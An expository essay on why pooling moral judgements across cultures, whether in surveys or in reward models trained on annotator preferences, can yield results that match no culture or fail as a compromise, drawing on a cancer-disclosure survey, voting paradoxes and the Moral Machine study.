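# Averaging moral judgements across cultures: when the pooled result represents no culture and is not an acceptable compromise

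## What is averaged, and what the average is for

Researchers, survey organisations and AI companies often collect moral judgements from people of several cultures and combine them into one result, such as a mean rating, a majority verdict, or an AI model trained on all the answers. They then use the result as a record of what people in general think. The method of combining hardly matters when people agree, but if they divide along cultural lines, the result can be a judgement that none of the cultures holds.

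*Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) reports a survey of 800 people aged 65 and over in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. Interviewers described a physician who finds that a patient has cancer that has spread to several parts of the body and is probably incurable, and asked whether the physician should tell the patient. Among Korean Americans 47 per cent said yes, among Mexican Americans 65 per cent, among European Americans 87 per cent and among African Americans 88 per cent (the figure in the abstract; the results text has 89). The mean is about 72 per cent, seven points from the nearest group and twenty-five from the farthest.

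A physician can't act on 72 per cent until someone turns it into a rule, usually by following the majority, which here means telling the patient. Large majorities of two groups support that rule, as does a clear majority of Mexican Americans, but a slim majority of Korean Americans do not. When asked whether the physician should also tell patients that they will probably die, 35, 48, 63 and 69 per cent of the four groups said yes. The average is 54 per cent, so the majority rule is again to tell, although most members of two groups disagree. When the interviewers asked who should decide about life support, the share choosing the patient ranged from 28 per cent of Korean Americans to 65 per cent of European Americans, and 57 per cent of Korean Americans chose the family.

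A pooled judgement of this kind can be criticised in two ways. It may fail as a representation because, over the cases in question, it does not match any group's own judgements. It may also fail as a compromise, meaning an option that each group can accept even if it is nobody's first choice. Either criticism can hold without the other, though people tend to treat them as one. For example, a pooled standard could represent a group well, agreeing with it on ninety-nine cases in a hundred, and still be unacceptable to that group because it requires something the group finds intolerable in the remaining case.

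The reverse also happens, and the cancer study contains a possible example. Blackhall and colleagues recommend that physicians ask patients whether they want to hear about their illness and make the decisions, or would rather have their family handle it. No group gave that answer to the yes-or-no question, and averaging the four percentages would not produce it. Many people in all four groups could probably accept it, but the researchers did not test this, and a family that thinks bad news takes away a patient's hope may feel that the physician's question already reveals the news. There was at least some common ground, since 90 per cent or more of every group thought the physician should tell the family.

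The survey is three decades old and covers volunteers from senior centres in one American county, so its exact percentages should not be generalised far. The underlying difference persists, though. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care*, a 2025 review, describes a comparison of American and Japanese oncologists in which 16.3 per cent of the Japanese and 6.9 per cent of the Americans deferred disclosure to the patient's family. This gap is much smaller than the survey's, although the question was different and the respondents were doctors.

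### How comparisons become a score

With a survey, anyone can look up the four group figures and see how they differ from the mean. AI developers pool judgements in a way that leaves less to look up. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, whose stages Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A language model first learns to imitate good answers that people have written. Then annotators, people whom the developer pays or invites to judge the model's output, choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers like these preference comparisons because qualities such as politeness or harmlessness are hard to write down as one correct answer, and choosing between two drafts is much easier than writing an ideal one.

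The comparisons train a second model, the reward model, which gives every response a numerical score. In practice it is usually a language model whose final layer engineers have swapped for one that outputs a single number. The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of responses a and b, the probability that an annotator prefers a is

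P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

When the two scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as a's score rises further above the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as likely as possible.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a doctor should tell a patient about incurable cancer. Response a recommends telling the patient, response b recommends leaving it to the family, and 72 per cent of annotators choose a. With the best-fitting scores, the formula also gives 0.72, so a's score must exceed b's by the natural logarithm of 0.72/0.28, or 0.94. (As a check, exp(−0.94) is 0.39, and 1/1.39 is 0.72.) The scores for b and a could be 0 and 0.94, or 10 and 10.94, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues stress.

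In the last stage, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. By then, the only remaining effect of the 28 per cent is that the lead is 0.94 rather than larger. The lead would be the same whether they had clicked carelessly or belonged to a culture that sees the matter differently.

That indifference comes from the standard method's assumption, noted by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, that there is one true reward function and every annotator's choices reflect it, apart from random noise. Sometimes this is right. The running example in Liu and colleagues' survey is a prompt asking who the president of South Africa is. One model named Jacob Zuma, the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a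 recent source, and the annotator preferred the second. An annotator who had chosen Zuma would have made a mistake, and it would be good for the others to outvote it. But people dispute whether a Korean-American respondent who would keep a diagnosis from the patient has made a mistake, and the data has the same format in both cases.

### How studies measure culture

To find out whether annotators divide by culture, researchers first need to know each annotator's culture. They most often use the cultural value map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from the World Values Survey, a series of national surveys running since the early 1980s. The map places countries on two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular values measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the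 axis from survival to self-expression values measures how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. The 2023 version covers 111 countries and societies, according to a university press release on idw, a German science news service.

The second axis is clearly related to the cancer question. Blackhall and colleagues describe the outlook of most of their Korean-American and Mexican-American respondents as family-centred, meaning that the family should hear the bad news and make the hard decisions.

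The map describes countries well. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, note that its two axes account for over 70 per cent of cross-national variance. This figure comes from a factor analysis of ten survey indicators and concerns differences between national averages, so it does not measure how well the map predicts an individual's views. Countries have also kept their relative positions for four decades, while countries as a group have moved towards the secular, self-expressive corner as populations have grown richer and better educated and had fewer children. The World Values Survey calls this movement an "emancipatory moral progression", which implies that this corner is better than the others, but the survey data cannot establish that.

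Researchers run into trouble when they use the map to label a person. Saakyan and colleagues searched for datasets in which people rate whether content is safe or harmful. Out of 1,062 candidate records, only eight datasets reported both the raters' demographics and anything about their geographical background, and none recorded which culture the raters identified with. Researchers have to use country of birth, residence, longest residence or nationality instead. Saakyan and colleagues prefer birth or longest residence to current residence, because recent immigrants may not have adopted the new country's values. They also rank birth above nationality, because raters with several passports may report whichever nationality gets them the best pay on a crowd-work platform.

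Grouping the Los Angeles respondents by country of residence would put all 800 in one cell, "United States", and hide the difference between 47 and 88 per cent. Counting years of residence would not solve this, because two thirds of the Korean Americans had lived in the country for more than ten years, and every one of them scored low on a scale of acculturation that covers language, media and social ties.

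Country of birth is the better guess, but it still treats a nation as a unit, and most moral variation is within nations. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) measured this for 243 survey variables, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. It used the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between countries divided by the total variance. This averaged 31 per cent for questions about sexuality, 26 per cent for religion, 13 per cent for the economy and 9 per cent for science and technology. Even on sexuality, where countries differed most, more than two thirds of the variation was between people in the same country. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached a similar view from three large datasets, two of them covering more than sixty countries each. They found more consensus than disagreement about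 which values matter most, and they reject strong claims that culture determines values.

Cultural differences can reverse a majority verdict even when they account for a modest share of the variance in answers. The four percentages in the cancer study imply that about 14 per cent of the variance lies between the ethnic groups and the other 86 per cent within them. Yet there is a gap of 41 points between groups, and the majority in one group gives the opposite answer.

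The group figures of 47 and 65 per cent are themselves averages. Among Korean Americans, 25 per cent of those aged 81 or over thought the physician should tell the patient the diagnosis, against 52 per cent of the younger ones. Among Mexican Americans, 93 per cent of those with annual incomes above $10,000 favoured telling, against 61 per cent of the poorer ones. Among European Americans, 81 per cent of Protestants favoured disclosing a terminal prognosis, against 61 per cent of the rest. The objection that an average hides a spread of opinion therefore applies as much to any group figure as to the pooled 72 per cent. An objection to pooling has to be that it hides a pattern which follows group lines and matters for the decision.

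### Two reasons to pool

One reason to pool judgements is to estimate the truth more accurately. If many people are estimating the same truth and their errors are independent, the errors tend to cancel. The statistician Francis Galton found that when visitors to a 1906 cattle fair guessed the slaughtered weight of an ox, the median guess was within 0.8 per cent of the real figure.

For verdicts, the classic statement is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that every judge has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that whether one judge is right has no bearing on whether another is (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021). Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of judges and approaches certainty. If each judge is right 60 per cent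 of the time, the majority among three judges is right 64.8 per cent of the time, and the majority among 1,001 is wrong less than once in ten billion cases.

Suppose now that the 1,001 judges come in roughly equal numbers from three cultures, and that the members of each culture are either all right or all wrong on any given case. Each culture is still right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other two. The majority is right when at least two cultures are. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432, which gives a total of 0.648. The 1,001 judges are only as reliable as three independent judges, and recruiting another ten thousand from the same cultures would not help. Adding two more cultures would raise the probability slightly, to 68.3 per cent. The evidential reason for averaging is therefore a reason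 to include more cultures, provided everyone is judging the same fact.

Real cultures do not err in perfect unison, so 64.8 per cent is the pessimistic end of the range, but fully independent errors are no more realistic. A secret ballot, or having annotators work alone, stops people from copying one another but does not make their errors independent, because anything that influences several judges at once correlates their errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry lists shared evidence, shared language and shared concepts among the usual causes, and sharing these is close to what it means to share a culture. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call Condorcet's independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which larger groups still do better than small ones but their reliability levels off below certainty. The ceiling is roughly the probability that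 the circumstances everyone shares favour the correct answer.

Shared circumstances can mislead almost everybody. Blackhall and colleagues recount a 1961 survey in which 90 per cent of American physicians did not tell cancer patients their diagnosis. By 1979, 97 per cent made it their policy to tell. Perhaps both majorities were right for their time, given how treatment and public attitudes to cancer had changed. If not, the large majority was wrong in one of those years, and polling more American physicians that year would only have made the wrong answer look firmer. By Condorcet's theorem, when each independent judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 1,001 judges is almost certain to be wrong.

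Averaging numerical ratings has a similar problem. The mean of many ratings converges on the truth only if the ratings are unbiased, that is, right on average. If whole cultures are biased in one direction, adding raters brings the mean closer to the truth plus the average bias.

The other reason for pooling is that people whom a decision affects should have an equal say in it, whether or not they are good judges. Voting theorists express part of this idea as anonymity, the requirement that the outcome stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give both kinds of reason for drawing on diverse feedback. They expect it to produce more accurate answers to factual questions, because a wider range of people is less likely to miss something, and a fairer system with broader buy-in.

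The two reasons can call for different weights. Someone who pools for accuracy should give more weight to better judges. For yes-or-no questions with independent voters, the most accurate rule is a majority vote weighted by competence, which anonymity forbids. An equal say can mean one person, one vote or one culture, one vote, and these give different pooled judgements whenever the groups differ in size. Blackhall and colleagues recruited 200 people per group so that they could compare the groups, and this is why the simple mean is 72. With 500 European Americans and 100 people from each of the other groups, the same opinions would have averaged 79. Neither version of equality guarantees an acceptable outcome, because a Korean-American respondent can have an equal vote, one out of 800, and still be outvoted.

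### What the evidential reason assumes about morality

The strength of the evidential reason depends on whether there is one truth for everybody to estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates two claims. Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies disagree deeply about morality, and that these disagreements matter much more than the agreements. Metaethical relativism is the claim that a moral judgement is true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. Surveys can provide evidence about the first, and Fischer and Schwartz's findings count somewhat against it. Surveys can't settle the second, because the 41-point gap is compatible both with one group being mistaken and with what philosophers call a faultless disagreement, in which nobody is.

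A universalist (a "moral objectivist" in the encyclopedia) holds that moral judgements are ordinarily true or false for everyone, and so can treat the answers of the four Los Angeles groups as evidence about a single fact. The 72 per cent is much weaker evidence than 800 independent opinions would be, because people in the same group may share influences on their views. A careful universalist would want to know whether anything the members of each group have in common might mislead them, and whether any group is better placed to judge. Universalism also allows doctors to treat patients differently. "Give patients the role they want" might be true everywhere and still require a doctor to speak frankly to one patient and say nothing to another. Blackhall and colleagues lean towards this view. They say that they do not want one set of moral rules for Korean Americans and another for European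 Americans, and they present the patient's choice of a family-centred approach as a broader understanding of autonomy.

For a relativist, the four groups are estimating four different things, and the mean of their answers estimates none of them. There is still an evidential reason to pool answers within a culture, where individual errors about its standard may cancel. The fact a jury theorem requires need only be settled before the vote, and a community's established standard could be such a fact. A relativist should not pool answers across cultures, but it is hard to identify where one culture ends and another begins. Korean Americans in the survey split almost evenly, and those over eighty differed from the rest by 27 points. If truth is relative to a group, the relativist has to decide whether that group is Korean Americans or elderly Korean Americans, and using a count of their answers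 to decide assumes what the count was supposed to establish.

Some versions of the jury theorem do not assume a single truth. Each voter tries to identify what is correct for himself or herself, and the collectively correct option is the one that is correct for most voters. Under suitable assumptions, a majority vote reliably picks that option. But this definition of collective correctness already favours the majority and ignores how badly the outcome serves everyone else. If a relativist needs one rule for a hospital that all four groups use, such a theorem can show that the vote has picked what suits most patients. This is not moral evidence that the others were wrong, so the case for overruling them has to rest on the equal say.

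## How an average can represent no culture

Whether a pooled judgement represents a culture depends on what has to match. The weakest standard requires only that the verdict on a single case be the one most members of the culture would give. A stricter standard requires the same pattern of approval and disapproval across many cases, and the strictest also requires the same reasons. A pooled judgement can match some culture's verdict on each case without matching any one culture's pattern across cases or its reasons.

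### Two peaks and an empty middle

Suppose people rate an action from −3 (very wrong) to +3 (very good). Half of them belong to a culture whose ratings cluster around −2, and the other half to one whose ratings cluster around +2. The mean is 0, or morally neutral, a view almost nobody holds. If one culture is slightly larger, the median (the middle person's rating) avoids this problem because it falls inside that culture's cluster. But the median is further than the mean from the smaller culture's ratings.

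Such clear separation is rarer than the picture suggests. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) explains that an equal mix of two bell curves with the same standard deviation has two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. A bell curve is dome-shaped within one standard deviation of its mean and bowl-shaped further out. If the means are less than two standard deviations apart, both curves are dome-shaped at the halfway point, so their sum has a single peak there. If the means are further apart, both curves are bowl-shaped at that point, so their sum has a dip. Human height is the usual textbook example of two peaks, but American men in their twenties averaged 69.3 inches and women 64.1, a gap of only 5.2 inches. Two peaks would need a gap of about 6.1 inches, so the combined heights have a single peak, and many people are of average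 height.

If two equal groups have means d standard deviations apart, the share of the total variance that lies between them is (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4). Their combined answers form two peaks only when d is greater than 2, so culture must account for more than half of the variation. In survey data from 59 countries, the share was 31 per cent for questions about sexuality, where countries differed most. For two equal groups, that corresponds to a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations and a single peak. Some pairs of countries may be much further apart, but a mean pooled over many countries also includes those in between. That few people hold views near the average is therefore a good objection to averaging two sharply opposed cultures, but a poor objection to averaging in general.

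### Average on everything

An average is more likely to represent no one when several things have to match at once. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, gave the classic demonstration, using measurements of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He chose ten body measurements useful for designing clothes, and counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a band that holds roughly the middle 25 to 30 per cent. He then eliminated the men who were not average, one measurement at a time. Height left 1,055 men, and chest left 302. The next seven measurements left 143, 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2, and the tenth left none.

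Suppose 30 per cent of men pass each of ten measurements and the measurements are unrelated. The chance of passing all ten is then 0.3 to the tenth power, or about one in 169,000. The expected number of such men in a group of 4,063 is 0.024, so finding none is unsurprising.

Body measurements are related, since tall men tend to have long arms and legs, and this raises the number of men who are average on several measurements at once. Among the 143 men with average height, chest and sleeve length, 51 per cent also had an average crotch height, compared with 27 per cent of the whole sample. If the measurements had been unrelated, the pass rates that Daniels reports would have left about 0.05 men after nine steps, but two remained. If the measurements had been perfectly correlated, every man who was average on one would have been average on all of them, and about a thousand would have remained.

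Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with a slightly wider band in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*. Three of 6,068 American soldiers fell within the band on all ten measurements, and none of 2,391 civilians from North America and Europe did. The three soldiers were all men, and no women were left after the sixth measurement. Men made up two thirds of the sample, so the pooled means were closer to theirs. When a smaller group differs from the larger one, its members are less likely to fall within the band on each measurement, and this disadvantage compounds as measurements are added.

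The same arithmetic applies to cultures. Suppose 30 per cent of 59 countries are close to the pooled mean on any one moral question, and the questions are unrelated. The expected number of countries close to the mean on all four of a set of four questions is 59 × 0.3⁴, or 0.48. But national averages on different questions are strongly correlated, which is why the cultural value map can describe countries well with only two axes. If two independent numbers determined a country's average on every moral question, about five of the 59 countries would be close to the mean on all of them. Researchers therefore have to measure whether any culture is close to average on a given set of questions.

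Whether an average represents a culture also depends on how close the two must be. Daniels's band was at least as wide as a clothing size, so a man outside it would probably have needed a different size. Moral surveys have no equivalent standard for when a difference matters. If all the countries nearly agree, a country half a standard deviation from the mean may differ from it only trivially.

### A pattern that nobody holds

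When scores on different questions are negatively correlated across cultures, two questions can be enough to produce an average that represents no culture. Suppose culture A scores a daughter refusing an arranged marriage at +3 and giving most of her salary to her parents at −1, while culture B scores them at −1 and +3. Both means are +1, so the pooled judgement approves of both actions, although each culture approves of one and disapproves of the other.

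Checking cases one at a time would not reveal the problem. When the only verdicts are approval for a mean above zero and disapproval for a mean below it, the pooled verdict on any single case agrees with at least one culture. Scores of zero or less cannot average to more than zero, so if the mean is positive, at least one culture gave a positive score and therefore approves. The same argument with the signs reversed covers disapproval. Both hold for any number of cultures and any positive weights.

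The guarantee no longer holds when there is a third option. If culture A scores three options +3, −3 and +1, and culture B scores them −3, +3 and +1, the third has the highest mean, although it is neither culture's favourite.

Majority voting ignores how strongly people feel, which makes a set of answers that nobody holds slightly harder to produce. Two majorities of the same voters must overlap, so with two questions, at least one voter is on the winning side of both. *The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, 1996) shows that this need not be true with three questions. If three people vote yes-yes-no, yes-no-yes and no-yes-yes, each question gets two yes votes out of three, so the result is yes-yes-yes, which nobody voted for.

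Brams and colleagues also found a real case. In 1990 California put 28 propositions on one ballot, and none of the 1.8 million Los Angeles County voters they studied was on the winning side of all of them. The length of the ballot makes this less remarkable, because 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations of answers. These voters could have used fewer than one per cent of them even if no two had voted alike. The fact that a pooled judgement matches nobody exactly on a long list of questions is therefore a weak objection to it.

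The problem is more serious when most people disagree with most of the result. Voting theorists call this Anscombe's paradox, and Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, describe it as a case in which the issue-by-issue majority result fails to win majority support as a package. Suppose five cultures of equal size judge three practices. A approves only of the first, B only of the second, C only of the third, and D and E approve of all three. Three of the five cultures approve of each practice, so the pooled judgement is to approve of them all. Yet A, B and C, a majority of the cultures, each disagree with two of the three verdicts. If they care equally about each practice, they would be closer to a standard that condemned all three.

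### Majorities that contradict one another

In that example, D and E at least hold the pooled view, but when the questions are logically connected, pooling can produce a set of answers that nobody could coherently hold.

Suppose a woman told a friend she would come to the friend's wedding, and the woman's father now objects. Three groups of equal size agree that she should go if her words were a promise and a promise outweighs a parent's objection, and that otherwise she should not. They answer as follows.

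| | She promised | A promise outweighs a parent's objection | She should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Group 2 | yes | no | no |
| Group 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every group is consistent, but the majority's answers are not, because they accept both premises and reject the conclusion that follows. Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. One majority may find that there was a valid contract, another that the defendant's conduct breached it, and a third that the defendant is not liable. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma and proves that it affects many methods besides majority voting. The proof covers methods that accept any combination of consistent individual views, treat all people alike, and treat all propositions alike. No such method can guarantee a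 set of collective answers that is complete, consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

Anyone who pools answers to connected questions therefore has to give something up. One option is to take votes only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them, which means the woman should go. Another is to take a vote only on the conclusion, which means she should stay at home. The groups' opinions are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on the procedure.

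When a group pools its members' premises rather than their verdicts, it can also reach a yes-or-no verdict that no member holds. In an example from List and Pettit, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They all think the sacrifice is worthwhile if and only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so two of the three accept each premise. Reasoning from the majority's premises therefore leads to the sacrifice, even though all three employees oppose it.

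A majority verdict can match one group's answers completely. This happens with an odd number of equal-sized groups if they can be ordered so that, on every question, all the groups that say yes are on one side and all those that say no are on the other. The majority then agrees with the middle group on every premise and on the conclusion. A majority verdict would represent one culture in this way if cultures differed only along the axis from traditional to secular values and their answers changed in this orderly way along it. The three groups in the table can't be ordered like this. With group 1 in the middle, the conclusion has a yes between two noes, and with group 1 at either end, one of the premises has a no between two yeses.

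### Agreement for opposed reasons

Even a verdict that everyone shares can fail to represent their views. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines a poor country with old traditions, separated by a river from a richer neighbour that is rapidly Westernising. An international organisation offers to pay for a bridge. One group expects the bridge to end the old way of life, and welcomes that. The other group loves the old way of life and expects it to survive, because the country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses. They think the bridge will only make life a little more convenient. Both groups want the bridge, but Mongin calls their agreement spurious unanimity and argues that it gives the organisation no reason to build.

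Suppose a bridge would either transform the country or only add a little convenience. Transformation is worth 6 to the modernisers and −10 to the traditionalists, convenience is worth 0 to the modernisers and 2 to the traditionalists, and having no bridge is worth 0 to both. The modernisers think the chance of transformation is 90 per cent, so the bridge's expected value to them is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The traditionalists think it is 10 per cent, so its expected value to them is 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. Both values are above 0, so both groups vote yes.

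Averaging the citizens' reasons instead of their votes gives a 50 per cent chance of transformation, a value of −2 for transformation, and a value of 1 for convenience. The expected value of the bridge is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5, so the pooled reasons count against a bridge that everybody wants. This calculation assumes that the two groups' values are on a common scale, which is disputable. Mongin argues that an observer who has only the citizens' reasons finds that they support opposite conclusions, and needs some further principle to choose between them. He does not conclude that the organisation should refuse.

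The problem can arise even when everyone makes the same predictions. In another version, everyone knows that the bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. A group that Mongin calls the cynics wants the traditional way of life to end but dislikes making the poor more comfortable, because better-off people will make more political demands. The sentimentalists want the poor to be more comfortable but regret losing the traditional way of life. Each group thinks that the effect it likes outweighs the other, so both support the bridge.

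Respondents in the Los Angeles cancer survey agreed almost unanimously that the physician should tell the patient's family, but they may similarly have had different reasons. Some may have wanted the family to know so that it could make the decisions, and others so that it could support the patient in making them. These two groups would probably disagree if the patient asked the doctor to keep the news from the family.

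If applied strictly, Mongin's standard would disqualify much ordinary agreement, because people seldom support anything for identical reasons. The standard is most persuasive when the reasons are opposed, so that one group considers something a benefit and the other considers it a drawback.

### Testing for a shared answer key

Anthropologists meet a related problem when informants disagree about their own culture. There may be one set of local beliefs that some informants know better than others, or no shared set at all. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, devised a way to tell which is the case without knowing the correct answers in advance. Their method became known as cultural consensus theory.

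The model assumes that every question has one culturally correct answer, the same for all informants, and that agreement between informants arises only because each of them knows some of these answers. Informant i has a competence Dᵢ, the probability of knowing the answer to a question without guessing. On a yes-or-no question, informants i and j give the same answer with probability

DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/2.

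With competences of 0.8 and 0.5, for example, two people should agree 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, or 70 per cent, of the time. Researchers work backwards from the observed rates of agreement. One pair's agreement rate gives only the product of their competences, but three or more informants form enough pairs to estimate each person's competence without knowing any of the correct answers. The researchers then reconstruct the answer key, giving more weight to more competent informants.

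Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who had answered 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions. The estimated competences correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the reconstructed key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was a question about the star of the film *Spartacus*, which most students got wrong.

Before pooling judgements, researchers can check whether all the informants share a single answer key. If they do, differences in competence should explain nearly all of the pattern of who agrees with whom. In a factor analysis, which explains many correlations by a few underlying variables, one factor should then be several times larger than the next, and every informant should have a positive value on it. If two cultures use different keys, a second large factor or some negative values should appear.

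Romney and colleagues applied the check to how people in one Guatemalan town classified 27 diseases. For contagion, the first four factors accounted for 69, 8, 5 and 3 per cent of the variance, which indicates one shared answer key. For whether diseases need "hot" or "cold" remedies, the figures were 23, 20, 10 and 10 per cent, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values on the first factor. The researchers looked for a separate subculture among the other 12 and found no common key there either. Classifying diseases as hot or cold by majority would therefore have described a belief system that these informants did not share.

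The method can be applied to values as well as factual beliefs. Romney and colleagues mention a study that measured how closely individuals matched shared values about disciplining children and used this to predict corporal punishment in their families. They warn that the method does not suit questions on which people have only individual preferences, so whether it suits a set of moral questions depends partly on whether people answer them from a common code.

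An average can pass the test and still be misleading. A shared key can be wrong, as the *Spartacus* question shows. Two cultures that agree on 95 cases and disagree on five might still produce one dominant factor, and Romney and colleagues advise against relying heavily on the reconstructed answer to any particular question. The test also uses only answers, so it can't detect spurious unanimity. If all the questions were about bridges, the modernisers and the traditionalists would appear to share a key.

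### A settlement that is nobody's own view

A defender of averaging can accept all of this and reply that a fair settlement need not be anybody's view. The yes-yes-yes result agrees with each of the three voters on two questions out of three. Adopting one voter's own list would satisfy that voter completely but agree with each of the others on only one question. The list that nobody holds is therefore the most even-handed one available. Brams and colleagues stress that their paradox does not show that most voters would prefer a different combination. Mongin, too, separates the legitimacy of a vote from agreement in preference. A president elected unanimously is democratically legitimate even if some voters, for strategic reasons, voted for a candidate they did not prefer.

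This reply works when people need one rule for everybody and nobody presents the rule as a shared conviction. Even then, whether the rule is acceptable depends on what the scores mean. In the example of the daughter, each culture gets a verdict that it scores at +3 and accepts one that it scores at −1. Both gain from this exchange if the scores measure how much each culture cares, but the pooled standard may be unacceptable to both if −1 marks something that a culture regards as wrong and will not trade away. A contradictory set of answers can't serve as a settlement, because people who reason from it can conclude both that the woman should go to the wedding and that she should not.

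The mean is also a defensible guess about a person whose views are unknown, because it has a smaller expected squared error than any other single guess. The squared distance between a randomly chosen person's ratings and the mean ratings is, on average, half the squared distance between the ratings of two randomly chosen people. By this measure, an Air Force tailor who had to cut every uniform to one set of measurements would do better to use the mean measurements than to copy a randomly chosen airman's, even though the mean fitted nobody.

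Neither defence justifies using an average to describe what a culture or humanity believes, or to predict what people would think about a new case. For those purposes, the pattern and the reasons have to be right as well as the verdict. An observer who knew only that everyone had voted for Mongin's bridge might expect them to welcome a railway that was certain to bring factories, but the traditionalists would be appalled by it.

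## Life-and-death dilemmas: shared order, different weights

Two large online studies have asked people around the world about accidents in which someone has to die. In both, countries mostly agree about which considerations matter and in which direction they count, but disagree about how much. This is a difference of weight, in which groups see the same considerations in a case but give them different importance. In a difference of understanding, groups take the same events to be different kinds of case. Averaging does some damage when groups differ in weight, though less than one might fear.

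### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 a team at the MIT Media Lab opened a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and two groups of characters in danger, and chose which group the car should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

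The dilemmas varied nine factors: species (humans or pets), number of lives, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve. Each session had 13 dilemmas. Two focused on each of the first six factors, while the other three factors varied at random. The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random.

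Several factors change at once, so a single choice does not reveal which of them mattered. The researchers separated the factors with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, this is the probability that people spare young characters minus the probability that they spare older ones, averaged over all combinations of the other factors. An AMCE of 0 would mean that age made no difference on average, and 1 that the young always survived. The result was 0.49. When young are set against old, one group always survives, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Players therefore spared the young about three times in four (probabilities of about 0.745 and 0.255).

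The other two strong preferences were for humans over pets, with an effect of 0.58, and for more lives over fewer. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

The researchers calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then used a clustering algorithm to group countries with similar profiles. This produced a Western cluster (North America and much of Europe), an Eastern cluster (including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia) and a Southern cluster (Latin America, France and some territories with French influence). The clusters broadly follow the cultural value map. They also appeared among people who looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so translation is unlikely to explain them.

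The preferences for sparing the young and people of high status were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Players in Southern countries also had a weaker preference than the others for sparing humans over pets, and stronger preferences for sparing women and the fit. Only the weak preference for sparing pedestrians and the moderate one for sparing people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters. The preference for people crossing legally still varied between individual countries, because players from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare jaywalkers.

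Some countries' preferences were weaker than others', but they were seldom reversed. Ng and Kasneci (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* that all 117 countries ranked on the project's website lean the same way on number, age and status. Awad and colleagues found a preference for sparing women in nearly all countries.

Individual characteristics made even less difference. Nearly half a million players filled in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. The researchers split the players into two groups on each characteristic, and no split reversed any of the nine preferences. For example, men and women both preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly. No characteristic shifted any effect by as much as 0.1.

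This is good evidence against the claim that the pooled result represents nobody. On all nine factors, the pooled preference has the same direction as the preferences of rich and poor, religious and secular, and left-wing and right-wing players. Each split divided players into only two groups, so a smaller group with the opposite preference could go unnoticed within one of them. But anyone who claims that the global directions reflect only one demographic's taste would need to identify such a group.

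### Same directions, opposite verdicts

Two cultures can agree on which way each consideration counts and still reach different verdicts when the considerations conflict. Suppose a car can spare either one child or three elderly people. Both cultures hold that it is better to spare more lives and better to spare the young than the old. Culture A counts youth as heavily as three extra lives, and culture B as heavily as one. The elderly group has two more lives, so A spares the child and B spares the three. The average weight for youth is two extra lives, which equals that difference, so the pooled standard is indifferent even though neither culture is. Here the cultures agree on which way each factor counts, whereas in the earlier example of the daughter's marriage and salary they gave opposite scores to each action.

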